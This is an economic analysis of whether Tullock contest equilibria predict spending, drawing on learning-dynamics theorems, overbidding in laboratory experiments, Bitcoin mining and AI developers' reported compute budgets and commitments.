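If every firm's effort is one unit too high, each firm sees a rival total that is n − 1 units too high. Its next effort is therefore too low by (n − 2)/(2 + n(a − 1)) units. Errors shrink if this number is below 1, which gives a simple condition for local stability, meaning that firms that start close enough to the equilibrium will return to it:

n(2 − a) < 4

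With constant unit costs (a = 1), two or three firms satisfy the condition, four are on the boundary, and five overshoot by more each time. With quadratic costs (a = 2), the left-hand side is zero, so best responses settle for any number of firms. To settle, five firms need a cost exponent above 1.2 and ten need one above 1.6. If the decisiveness r is below 1, a/r replaces a. If r were ½, the value that matches the returns to research in Gan's model, a/r would be 2 for developers that bought compute at a flat price, and their best responses would settle.

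Repeated best responses can move firms away from the equilibrium when the firms share an error. With five firms and constant unit costs, if all firms adjust at the same time, a difference between two firms' efforts shrinks to three eighths of its size in each period, but a common error grows by half. Taking turns prevents this growth. If all five firms start one unit above their equilibrium effort, the first to move ends 1.5 units below it. The second then faces rivals whose total effort is 1.5 units too high, instead of four, so it ends only 0.56 units below its equilibrium effort.

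The table shows efforts for five firms with a prize of 1, a unit cost of 1 and a starting effort of 0.05 each. The equilibrium effort is 0.16 each. For a prize of $1 trillion, each firm's budget would be $50 billion at the start and $160 billion in equilibrium. For fictitious play, in which firms best-respond to the average of their rivals' past efforts, the table gives each firm's average effort so far.

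| Period | Full jumps | Half steps | Fictitious play (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.247 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.163 | 0.158 |
| 3 | 0.127 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| 4 | 0.205 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| 5 | 0.086 | 0.160 | 0.160 |

If all five firms move straight to their best responses each period, each first raises its budget from $50 billion to $247 billion because its rivals are spending little. Rival spending is then so high that each firm cuts to $6 billion, which makes a large budget attractive again, and the swings continue. If the firms instead move only halfway to their best responses each period, they are within 2% of the equilibrium after two periods.

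Under quadratic costs, firms that jump all the way to their best response also converge to the equilibrium. If the five firms again start at 31% of their equilibrium effort, their next four efforts are 125%, 90%, 104% and 98% of the equilibrium level. To predict whether developers would overshoot, an analyst therefore needs to know how many there are and to estimate how steeply their costs rise.

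Elkind and colleagues show that the safe step size shrinks as the number of firms grows. With identical firms and constant unit costs, they construct a cycle for any step above 4/n, and the slope formula gives the same limit for local stability. Five firms can close up to 80% of the gap between their current effort and their best response each period, ten can close 40%, and twenty can close 20%. In one of their examples, the step is 6/n, which is a full jump to the best response if there are six firms, and the firms alternate between 10% and 140% of their equilibrium effort.

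Larger cost differences also require smaller steps for convergence. Elkind and colleagues simulate two firms with unit costs sixteen times apart, each closing half the gap to its best response per period. The firms enter a six-period cycle in which the weaker firm's effort ranges from 39% to 189% of its equilibrium level and the stronger firm's from 79% to 119%. In further simulations, the largest step that converged was about inversely proportional to the cost ratio. By the slope formula, the limit is 8d/(d + 1)² for a cost ratio of d, which is 44% of the gap at a ratio of 16 and 8% at a ratio of 100.

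Elkind and colleagues also prove that small enough steps always converge if every firm must make some minimum effort. The step size their proof allows is proportional to the cube of that minimum, with the minimum expressed as a fraction of the effort at which the lowest-cost firm would spend the whole prize. For five firms with constant unit costs and a minimum of 1%, the proof covers steps of only about a ten-millionth of the gap. The half steps in the table still converge, so the bound is probably far stricter than necessary. But a developer that revises its budget once a year takes much larger steps than the theorem covers, so the evidence for convergence in that case comes from simulations and from calculations near the equilibrium.

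### Responding to the average of the past

In fictitious play, each firm plays its full best response to the average of its rivals' past efforts. The newest effort makes up half of that average in the second period, a third in the third, and a tenth in the tenth, so the average moves in smaller and smaller steps even though no firm deliberately limits its adjustment.

In the five-firm example, the first response is the same overreaction as before, 0.247, because the firms have only one period to look back on. They then respond to the average of the two periods, 0.149, instead of to 0.247, so their next response is 0.177, then 0.163 and 0.161.

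Elkind and colleagues prove that the averages and the efforts both converge for any number of firms with convex costs, even if the costs differ between firms. Earlier work had proved this only for two contestants choosing from a finite list of efforts. The theorem covers any weighted average whose steps shrink towards zero and add up to infinity. The steps must shrink so that they eventually become small enough to be safe, and their sum must be infinite because otherwise firms that started far from the equilibrium could stop short of it. The steps 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet both conditions, but 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on fail the second because they add up to only about 0.64.

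The theorem guarantees only slow progress. Once the steps are small enough, each one removes at least a fraction of total regret equal to the step's size. With steps of 1/t, regret falls at least as fast as 1/t, so cutting it to a tenth can take ten times as many periods. Regret falls much faster for the five firms in the table, but it may not for firms that differ from one another. AI developers also have few annual budgets to average.

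The theorem also requires a positive minimum effort, which can change the equilibrium. When A pays $1 a ticket and B pays $9, B buys only 2 tickets at the equilibrium. If every firm had to buy at least 5, B would have to buy more, and A would respond to that increase. The minimum also prevents firms from leaving the contest, although with constant unit costs some of them should leave.

Fictitious play does not converge in every competitive game. *On the Role of Tie-Breaking Rules in the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Heymann, 2026) studies a two-bidder auction in which the higher bid wins and the winner pays its bid. Each bidder values the item at either 0 or 1 and can bid 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. If tied bidders have an equal chance of winning, fictitious play moves away from the equilibrium and into a stable cycle. If tied bidders get nothing instead, it converges to an equilibrium of the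 modified auction. In a Tullock contest, a slightly larger effort earns a slightly larger chance of winning. If the developer of the top-ranked AI model took the whole market, however, a tiny lead could decide the outcome, as in the auction, and the theorem for Tullock contests would not apply.

### What the theorems leave open

Elkind and colleagues do not know whether firms that move in small discrete steps always converge when the minimum effort is zero. When a firm's rivals make almost no effort, its best response can be extremely sensitive to what they do. In the plain raffle, if a rival goes from one ticket to two, a firm's best response rises from about 13 tickets to 18. There may therefore be no single step size that ensures convergence from every starting point.

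It is also unclear whether firms converge when they adjust at different speeds. If every firm speeds up or slows down by the same factor, they follow the same path and still converge. If speeds can change arbitrarily, they may not, because the firms could alternate between moving and standing still, which recreates the cycles that arise from taking turns. Elkind and colleagues expect firms with different but constant speeds to converge, such as when one always adjusts twice as fast as its rival, but they have no proof. The slope formula supports their guess for two firms near the equilibrium. Unless the two are equally strong, the stronger firm's best response rises with its rival's effort while the weaker firm's falls, which pulls both back to the equilibrium at any constant speeds.

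Firms may also follow different rules from one another. Ben Mazziane, Mboulou Moutoubi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games*, simulate up to twenty bidders who divide a resource in proportion to their bids. When every bidder jumped fully to its best response, bids settled within 15 rounds. When bidders used two different rules, bids sometimes failed to reach the equilibrium, though average payoffs stayed close to their equilibrium values. These bidders value each extra share of the resource less than the one before, whereas a standard Tullock contestant values every percentage point equally. That difference probably explains why twenty of them can settle using full jumps when five Tullock contestants with constant unit costs cannot. The simulations still suggest that an equilibrium forecast of spending could be wrong even when average payoffs are close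 to their predicted values.

All the rules above also assume that a firm knows at least the total of its rivals' efforts. In a contest with a single winner, it might learn only whether it won, a case that Elkind and colleagues leave for future research. The firm could infer little about its best response from wins and losses alone. In the earlier example with five identical developers, raising effort by a quarter lifted a firm's chance of winning only from 20% to about 24%, and the firm would need hundreds of contests to notice the difference. A developer could not collect that many results from the AI race, so it would have to estimate its rivals' compute from other evidence, such as financial reports, chip orders or the models they release.

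### From convergence to prediction

Elkind and colleagues call the equilibrium a reliable predictor because they consider an equilibrium more believable if players can reach it by following their own incentives, without working out the whole game. Several simple rules lead to the same equilibrium, so a forecaster doesn't need to know which rule the firms follow. This is an advantage over an argument that only shows an equilibrium exists.

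But all those rules assume that firms move towards their best responses, and the theorems provide no evidence that miners, drug companies or AI developers do. The high bids that Chowdhury and colleagues observed are therefore compatible with the theorems, but they count against calling the equilibrium a reliable predictor.

Convergence also does not guarantee that firms value the prize correctly. The proof allows each firm to have its own valuation, and it holds whether or not that valuation is correct. Suppose five developers with constant unit costs all value a $1 trillion prize at $1.5 trillion. If they adjust gradually, they will converge to spending $240 billion each instead of $160 billion. Their combined spending will be $1.2 trillion, more than the prize is worth. A forecast based on the prize's true value will be a third too low, even though the firms best-responded throughout.

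The theorems also assume that the prize and the costs stay fixed while the firms adjust. If chip prices, algorithms or expected profits change faster than budgets do, the equilibrium moves before the firms reach it, and the proofs don't limit how far their spending can be from it. Fictitious play tracks such changes especially poorly because it weights a rival's budget from ten years ago the same as last year's. The equilibrium is therefore most likely to predict spending when developers know roughly what their rivals are doing and can adjust faster than the contest changes.

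## How people spend in laboratory contests and in Bitcoin mining

A laboratory is the easiest place to check whether people move towards their best responses, because the experimenter sets the prize and the costs and so can calculate the equilibrium in advance.

### The standard experiment

One part of the experiment in *Contests with sequential moves* (Nelson and Ryvkin, 2024) used a typical design. In it, 81 students played 25 rounds in groups of three, with new groups in every round. Each student received 240 points per round and could spend any number of them on chances to win a 240-point prize. In equilibrium, each student would spend 53 points and each group 160. The average student spent 85 and the average group 255, which was more than the prize. Spending fell with practice, but in the last five rounds it was still 50% above the equilibrium.

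Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 laboratory contests. In 28 of them, participants spent significantly more than the equilibrium predicts. The median excess was 72%. Among the 28 it ranged from 10% to 256%, and in several experiments participants lost money on average. The rules of the other two left little room to overspend; one capped spending at 20 when the prize was 72.

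Chowdhury and Marini (2023) reanalysed the same 30 experiments in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*. They estimate that each additional contestant raises the excess by about 20 percentage points. In contests that participants played only once, the excess was about 45 points higher than in repeated contests against changing opponents. Overspending rises with participants' budgets until the budget reaches about 1.4 times the prize, then falls. These estimates are rough because they rest on 39 averages from five Western countries, and Chowdhury and Marini lacked the data to give more precise experiments more weight.

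### Shared prizes and rising costs

Most of these experiments have a single winner and constant unit costs, and AI development may have neither. In *Overbidding and overspreading in rent-seeking experiments*, Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy (2014) varied both. They had 144 students play 30 rounds in groups of four for a prize of 80 francs, an experimental currency. Some students competed for the whole prize, while others divided it in proportion to their efforts. An effort of x cost either x francs or x²/30 francs. The equilibrium effort is 15 in all four versions, which costs 15 francs under the linear rule and 7.5 francs under the quadratic one.

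| Prize | Unit costs | Equilibrium effort | Average effort | Equilibrium spending | Average spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One winner | Constant | 15 | 26.2 | 15 | 26.2 |
| Shared | Constant | 15 | 23.0 | 15 | 23.0 |
| One winner | Rising (quadratic) | 15 | 29.0 | 7.5 | 39.4 |
| Shared | Rising (quadratic) | 15 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 12.9 |

When students shared the prize and faced quadratic costs, their effort was only 18% above the equilibrium, but their spending was 72% above it. If every student had chosen the average effort of 17.7, spending would have been 10.4 francs, or 39% above the equilibrium. The rest of the excess arose because effort varied. Under quadratic costs, raising effort from 15 to 25 adds more to spending than lowering it from 15 to 5 saves. The equilibrium might therefore predict AI developers' compute fairly well and still badly underestimate their budgets.

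With a single winner and quadratic costs, students spent more than five times the equilibrium amount, and each group spent nearly twice the prize. Compared with constant costs, quadratic costs made high efforts very expensive and low efforts almost free. Under constant costs, 8 of the 36 students in the single-winner version had effectively stopped competing by the second half of the experiment. Under quadratic costs, most chose efforts between 20 and 30. Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy think that the extra participation at least offset the reduction in high efforts.

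Sharing the prize clearly made a difference with quadratic costs, although in theory it should not. With constant costs, the difference was too small to be statistically clear. If people in companies behave similarly, developers who share a market should stay closer to the equilibrium than developers who believe one of them will win everything.

Average effort fell during the first 15 rounds in all four versions and then levelled off above the equilibrium. Students also differed widely from one another, although the equilibrium effort is the same for everyone. In the single-winner version with constant costs, the standard deviation of students' typical efforts ranged from 18 to 24 across sessions, which is more than the equilibrium effort. With a shared prize and quadratic costs, the standard deviation was only 3 or 4.

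### Larger groups

In equilibrium, each contestant spends less when there are more rivals. Lim, Matros and Turocy (2013) tested this in *Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests*, with groups of two, four and nine competing for a prize of 1,000. The equilibrium amounts are 250, 188 and 99 per person. According to Sheremeta, participants exceeded these by 30%, 61% and 230%, spending about 325, 302 and 326. People in larger groups thus spent about as much as people in pairs, and each group of nine spent almost three times the prize in total.

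The model also fails here to describe how people adjust their spending. In the groups of nine, a participant's eight rivals together spent about 2,600 on average for a prize of 1,000, so the best response to that average was to spend nothing. Lim and colleagues found that people in small groups tended to change their spending in the direction that would have earned them more, while people in larger groups were as likely to change it in the wrong direction as in the right one.

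If AI developers behaved like these participants, mergers that reduced four identical firms to two would cut total spending by nearly half. Each remaining firm would spend about as much as before, whereas in the raffle model it would spend more.

### How people respond to heavy spending

Wu and Bayer (2025), in *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?*, compared people's efforts directly with their best responses. In their main experiment, 124 students each competed with one rival for shares of a prize over 20 rounds. They could also cheat to make their effort more effective, and the calculated best responses allow for that. Average effort was 15% to 32% above the equilibrium, depending on the rules about fines.

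Wu and Bayer plotted each student's effort against the best response to the rival's effort, and the fitted curve lay above the best response everywhere. The gap was smallest when the rival was near the equilibrium, where most of the observations were, and largest when the best response was close to zero. Wu and Bayer attribute the large gap to students who answered a very aggressive rival with high effort of their own, and they describe some of these exchanges as feuds. But part of the pattern arises because effort cannot be negative, so any mistake is an overshoot when the best response is zero. A low best response also doesn't always mean that the rival was aggressive, because it is low when the rival makes almost no effort too.

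Contests in which people move one after another give clearer evidence, because later players see what earlier players spent before choosing. In another part of Nelson and Ryvkin's experiment, three students moved in turn. In equilibrium, the first player spends 86 points to discourage the others, who then spend 63 and 40. In the last five rounds, the students spent 60, 53 and 69, so the third player spent the most instead of the least. The group's total of 182 points was still statistically indistinguishable from the predicted 189, so total spending alone would have made the equilibrium look accurate.

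People overspend somewhat less when they have better information. Sheremeta describes an experiment by Fallucchi, Renner and Sefton in which participants played 60 rounds. Feedback made their efforts more alike and reduced overspending in the long run, and so did dividing the prize instead of drawing a winner. In an experiment by Masiliūnas, Mengel and Reiss, overspending fell when people faced computer opponents whose moves they knew in advance. Both results suggest that people learn slowly because they can infer little from a raffle's outcome about whether they chose well. Several experiments also found that people spend more in the round after a win, although winning a random draw doesn't change the best response.

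### Why people overspend

Mistaken beliefs about rivals cannot explain averages this high. If a contestant spends x and its rivals spend a total of s on a prize worth V, one more unit of spending adds at most V·s/(x + s)² to its expected winnings. This is never more than V/(4x), because (x + s)² is always at least 4xs. In a raffle with constant unit costs, each unit spent beyond a quarter of the prize therefore costs more than it adds to expected winnings, whatever the rivals do. A quarter of the prize was 60 points in Nelson and Ryvkin's raffle, where the average student spent 85. It was 250 in the experiment by Lim and colleagues, where the averages were above 300 in groups of every size.

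Attitudes to risk do not explain the overspending either. Sheremeta notes that people who dislike risk or losses generally spend less in these experiments, and most people dislike both. Some theorists have suggested that people overestimate small chances of winning and underestimate large ones. That could explain overspending in large groups, but in groups of two it predicts that each player will spend 13% of the prize, when the equilibrium is 25% and players actually spend more than that.

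Mistakes explain more of the overspending than a desire to win does. Sheremeta ran a four-player contest for a prize of 120, with an equilibrium of 22.5, and gave some participants a budget of 60 and others a budget of 40. Neither limit should matter to someone who wants to spend 22.5. The first group spent 29.3 on average and the second 21.0, close to the 30 and 20 they would have averaged by choosing at random. A desire to win would push spending above 22.5 in both groups, so it cannot explain the second group's average. The larger budget also made the first group richer, which may have contributed to its higher spending. The raffle with numbered tickets described earlier also suggests that mistakes cause overspending, since a clearer presentation reduced it without changing anyone's incentives.

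But some people seem to enjoy winning. In another of Sheremeta's experiments, more than 40% of participants paid for a chance to win a prize of zero, and those who paid more also tended to spend more when the prize was worth money. They may have been confused, or may have felt that the experimenter expected them to bid.

Nelson and Ryvkin tested whether this explanation carries over from one contest to another. When everyone moved at once, an extra pleasure of winning worth 120 points, half the prize, would account exactly for the students' spending in the last five rounds. If students who moved in turn had felt the same pleasure, each group would have spent 284 points, but they spent 182. A single fixed value of winning therefore cannot explain both results.

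Spite and imitation both involve comparing oneself with rivals. Suppose four contestants compete for a prize of 100 and each spends the equilibrium amount of 18.75, for a profit of 6.25. If one of them raises its spending to 25, its profit falls to 5.77, but each rival's profit falls further, to 4.33. The overspender now earns the most, so anyone who copies the top earner, or who cares more about being ahead than about profit, will also move to 25. Once all four spend 25, they spend the whole prize between them and earn nothing. With n contestants and a prize of V, this level of spending is V/n each, which exceeds the equilibrium by a factor of n/(n − 1).

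*Selection Pressure in Repeated Contests* (Duffy, Holdahl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 336 students played this contest in groups of four. After each round there was a 10% chance that a newcomer would replace one of the players. In half of the sessions, the newcomer replaced whoever had earned least in that round, and in the other half a random player. After the early rounds, players in the sessions that replaced the lowest earner spent 25.0 on average, exactly the amount that protects a player from falling behind. Players in the other sessions spent 27.7 on average, and their choices varied much more.

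Participants saw only their opponents' average spending and earnings, so they could not have copied the best performer. The result suggests that wanting to stay ahead can produce overspending without imitation. That motive doesn't explain why the randomly replaced players, who had no reason to stay ahead, spent even more. Mistakes probably account for much of that difference, because the threat of replacement made spending lower and steadier.

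### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mining is a similar contest between real businesses. About every ten minutes, the network pays a reward to one miner, and each miner's chance of receiving it equals its share of the network's computing power. The software therefore imposes Tullock's success function with a decisiveness of 1. The prize is also public, at 3.125 bitcoins plus transaction fees since April 2024, and bitcoins have a market price. For AI, an analyst has to estimate both the success function and the prize.

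Miners' costs are harder to observe, because they depend on what each miner pays for electricity and machines. Even an exact match between spending and the equilibrium would be weak evidence for the Tullock model. With many small miners and constant unit costs, the model predicts that they spend almost the entire reward, but so does any theory in which newcomers enter until profits disappear, such as Thum's. A miner with a thousandth of the computing power also hardly needs to consider any particular rival, so its behaviour is little guide to how five large developers would respond to one another.

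Changes in the prize provide a better test. If machines and electricity were available at a constant price, a doubling of the bitcoin price should double computing power. Between October 2020 and April 2021 the price rose about sixfold, while the network's computing power rose by less than a third. Chips were scarce, and miners who ordered new machines had to wait months for them. In the meantime, anyone who already owned machines made unusually large profits. The miners may well have been best-responding when they placed their orders, but their computing power was far below the equilibrium for the new price. (They also had reason to doubt that the price would last, and by July it had fallen by about half.)

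A second shock came in mid-2021, when China banned mining and roughly half of the network's computing power went offline within weeks. Each remaining machine then earned about twice as many bitcoins as before. This gave miners a strong incentive to expand, but computing power still took about half a year to recover.

Computing power also adjusts slowly when the prize falls. In April 2024 the reward for each block halved overnight, as the software had always specified, but most miners kept their machines running. They had already paid for the hardware, so mining was worthwhile as long as it covered the electricity bill. Computing power can therefore stay above the level at which buying new machines would be profitable.

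Elkind and colleagues' model of gradual adjustment leaves out such delays, because its firms start to close the gap immediately. AI developers also face delays with chips and data centres. A developer's capital expenditure in one year may therefore reflect what it believed about the prize and its rivals a year or more earlier. Comparing that spending with an equilibrium calculated from today's expectations could make a careful company look irrational.

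### From students and miners to company boards

The students had little reason to be careful. In Nelson and Ryvkin's raffle, a student who spent twice the equilibrium amount while two rivals each spent the equilibrium amount would lose about 13 points of expected profit, or 67 cents. The experimenters paid out only one of the 25 rounds, so the expected cost of the mistake was under three cents. In the earlier example with five developers and a prize of $1 trillion, a developer that doubled its spending from $160 billion to $320 billion would lose about $27 billion of expected profit, so its board could justify paying for a great deal of analysis to avoid the mistake.

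Companies also make decisions in groups. Sheremeta reports that pairs who decided together spent 25% less than individuals did, and their choices varied less. This suggests that simple errors, which explain much of the overspending by students, should be smaller when companies decide.

Other differences suggest that developers may overspend more than the students did. The students had 20 or 30 rounds to learn from, whereas a developer may get only a few chances to see whether a budget paid off. People also spent less in these experiments when they had earned their budgets than when the experimenter gave them the money, and boards spend money that comes largely from investors. Past spending may matter too. In *Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, Goel, Yan and Zeidel (2025) studied a two-stage contest in which the higher total bid wins for certain. Participants who had spent more in the first stage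 tended to bid more in the second, although they could not recover that money.

Executives may also be more confident than students. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) models contestants who overestimate how much their own effort affects the outcome. In the model, overconfidence always attracts more entrants and can push total spending above the value of the prize. But when overconfidence is already high relative to the number of contestants, further overconfidence lowers spending, presumably because a contestant who feels sure of winning sees little point in spending more.

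In the experiment by Duffy and colleagues, the threat of elimination brought spending down to V/n, which is still a third above the equilibrium for four players. This result only partly supports economists' long-standing argument that markets eliminate firms that fail to maximize profit. With five developers, V/n would be 25% above the equilibrium, or $200 billion each instead of $160 billion. This estimate would apply to developers that mainly fear falling behind, for example because investors and researchers leave whichever company is last.

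Outsiders would find such overspending hard to recognize, because a board that overspends by 72%, the median in Sheremeta's review, has the same budget as one that best-responds to a prize 72% larger. An independent estimate of the prize would distinguish the two only if its margin of error were smaller than the overspending.

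## What AI developers spend on compute and talent

Comparing a developer with the equilibrium requires knowing how much it puts into the contest, and several published figures appear to measure this. Anthropic's compute bill was $9.9 billion for July to September 2026 and $18.8 billion for the first nine months of the year. By November it had also promised to pay suppliers about $895 billion over periods of up to twenty years. All three figures appear in headlines as spending on compute.

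Suppose a cloud company buys servers for $6 billion and rents them to an AI developer for $1.5 billion a year under a five-year contract. The cloud company reports $6 billion of capital expenditure this year. The developer reports a compute expense of $1.5 billion this year, no capital expenditure, and a new commitment of $7.5 billion. These figures add up to $15 billion for $6 billion worth of machines. In the contest model, the developer's spending this year is at most $1.5 billion, and less if it uses some of the servers to answer customers' questions instead of to do research.

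### Capital expenditure

The biggest cloud companies tell investors how much they expect to invest during the year and update the figure each quarter. Fitzgerald collected their guidance for 2026, shown here in billions of dollars.

| Company | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
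| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Microsoft's January figure is an estimate, so some of its apparent $30 billion increase may reflect a correction to that estimate rather than a change of plan. Its October cut came from late deliveries of capacity by other companies, according to Fitzgerald, and not from a wish to spend less. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Microsoft's finance chief as saying that demand still exceeded supply.

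Guidance is also only a forecast. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and over $515 billion in the first nine months. They would have to spend about $205 billion in the last quarter to reach the bottom of their combined guidance range. Alphabet would have to spend $63–73 billion to meet its own guidance, after spending $51 billion in the third quarter.

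These budgets are much too broad to measure effort in the AI race. Of the $79 billion that Amazon invested in the third quarter, $51 billion went to its cloud division, which mostly serves other businesses. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, used slightly less than half of Alphabet's AI compute at the end of 2025. Meta's laboratory used roughly half of Meta's, and Meta used much of the rest to choose posts and advertisements. If DeepMind received the same share of Alphabet's new capacity, a budget of $200 billion would include less than $100 billion for the laboratory. If half of that went to serving users, less than $50 billion would go to research.

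Meta's capital expenditure also excludes the computing it rents from Google, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, which pay for the machines from their own budgets. Fitzgerald adds that Meta will lease data centres in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion to build, and has agreed to invest only 20% of that.

Much of what the companies buy also lasts more than a year. Alphabet spent about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years, and 35% on data centres, which last between seven and forty years. Spread over those lifetimes, the quarter's $51 billion comes to roughly $6–8 billion a year.

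### What the laboratories pay for compute

OpenAI and Anthropic own little of the hardware they use, so their compute expense is closer to spending in the contest model than a cloud company's capital expenditure is. Anthropic's expense is better documented because the company had to disclose its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that the expense rose from $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026. According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, it was $9.9 billion in the third quarter, which was more than in the previous two quarters together and nearly five times as much as a year earlier.

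Anthropic's compute may not have grown as fast as its compute bill. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that $5.0 billion of compute came under short-term commitments, at a significantly higher price than comparable compute under its multi-year deals. About half of the quarter's bill therefore bought less compute per dollar than the rest. Prices also rose across the market. By May, Epoch AI estimated that the hourly rent of AI chips had risen about 30% that year, enough to raise a developer's bill by the same proportion with no extra computing.

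OpenAI has not yet listed its shares, so the best figures come from leaks. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025*, published in the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, drew on audited accounts, which the *Financial Times* verified. OpenAI's costs rose from $12.4 billion in 2024 to $34 billion in 2025. About $19 billion of the 2025 total went on research and development and close to $6 billion on sales and marketing, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026).

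Compute made up about half of the $34 billion. Epoch AI cites press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. It also cites testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount, which implies a little under $17 billion that year. Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up* reports from the audited accounts that OpenAI paid Microsoft, its largest compute supplier, $17.2 billion. The three figures may not be fully independent, and some of the Microsoft payments may have bought other things, but the figures are close enough that the total is unlikely to be far from $16–17 billion.

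For 2026, most headlines about OpenAI give its cash burn, which is cash paid out minus cash taken in. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the expected $45 billion is about 80% above an earlier forecast. Burn is a poor guide to spending because it also depends on revenue. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, reports that OpenAI expects to burn $40 billion in 2027, while its revenue triples from $35 billion to about $105 billion. If customers pay at about the time OpenAI records the revenue, its spending would rise by about four fifths, from roughly $80 billion in 2026 to $145 billion in 2027, even as its burn fell by a ninth.

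Operating costs, which equal revenue plus the operating loss, give a fairer comparison of the two laboratories. Dina reports that OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter and an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, including the cost of paying staff in stock, so its operating costs were about $23.5 billion. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's were $17.5 billion.

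### Commitments and long-run targets

Multi-year commitments show how much a company expects to need, but reports count them differently. In September 2026, the first accounts of Anthropic's listing documents put its commitments at $518 billion (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition*, 2026). A month later, Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) put them at $542–567 billion. On 2 November, Anthropic amended its filing and gave a total of $895.4 billion.

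Rijo explains that the October filing had left the overall total blank. The November figure covers purchases and leases signed both before and after the end of September, so it does not show that Anthropic signed more than $300 billion of new contracts in a week. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, had already counted about $800 billion of chip contracts in the October version. The November total also excludes a further $150–175 billion of estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

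No one can turn the $895 billion total into an annual budget without the payment schedule. Forlini describes contracts that last between one and twenty years. Spread evenly over twenty years, the total would be about $45 billion a year, not far above the annualized third-quarter bill. Over ten years, it would be about $90 billion a year.

OpenAI's long-run spending figures are targets, not contracts. In February 2026 it told investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. In July, Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, reported a projection of $750 billion by the same year. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, describes a July presentation that gives $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. Stan warns that the February figure covered compute while the presentation's covered "computing power and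 infrastructure", so part of the 43% increase may come from a broader definition. The $750 billion and $856 billion figures both date from July and may be two counts of the same plan, so it is safer to treat them as one revision.

OpenAI's plan to spend $856 billion over five years averages $171 billion a year, but the spending must be heavily weighted towards the later years. If OpenAI spends $50 billion in 2026, about $800 billion remains for the following four years, or $200 billion a year. Using the five-year average for 2026 would overstate that year's spending more than threefold.

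### Counting the same chips twice

Adding the cloud companies' capital expenditure to the laboratories' compute bills counts many machines twice. About half of OpenAI's costs in 2025 were payments to Microsoft, which had bought data centres and chips partly to serve OpenAI. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Forlini reports that between May and October 2026 it also agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for compute through 2029.

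Commitments overlap in the same way. Anthropic's amended filing lists about $121 billion owed to Google's cloud business. Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, some of them presumably for equipment that Anthropic will use. Adding the two figures would count that equipment twice, once when Alphabet orders it and again when Anthropic rents it.

Some AI developers also buy compute from their own investors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, and they sell it compute and buy its models. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a laboratory that then spends the money on the investor's servers, the laboratory has spent $10 billion on compute, but adding the investment to that figure would count the same effort twice.

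The simplest remedy is to attribute compute only to whoever decides how to use it. This leaves some borderline cases, such as when cloud companies sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own platforms. Epoch AI estimates that including the compute behind those sales would raise each laboratory's total by about a quarter. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a laboratory may not be able to move this capacity to research, which seems a good reason to leave it out of a measure of effort.

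### Research or serving customers

AI developers use part of their compute to build better models and the rest for inference, which means running finished models for users. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion (60%) on research and development compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion (40%) on inference. Epoch AI calls these estimates somewhat speculative because they rest on press reports, but their total of $6.8 billion fits the accounts that Anthropic later published. Anthropic reported $4.4 billion for the first nine months of 2025, which would leave $2.4 billion for the fourth quarter. That is between the $2.0 billion for the third quarter and the $3.3 billion for the first quarter of 2026.

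Anthropic devoted an even larger share to research in the first half of 2026. Downing reports from the filing that most of the $8.9 billion went to research and development and that, by the company's estimate, less than a third went to serving customers. That leaves at least about $6 billion for research and any other uses in six months, compared with $4.1 billion for research in all of 2025.

OpenAI's share has moved the other way. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's 2024 spending at about $5 billion for research and $1.8 billion for inference. For 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the split at roughly half and half, which would mean about $8 billion for research. Another Epoch AI estimate, based on a projection made during the year, was about $9 billion. In its audited accounts, OpenAI recorded $10.6 billion of its payments to Microsoft as research and development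 and $6.1 billion as the cost of producing its revenue. A range of $8–11 billion covers all three figures for 2025 research. If OpenAI also divided its planned $50 billion for 2026 equally, research would get about $25 billion.

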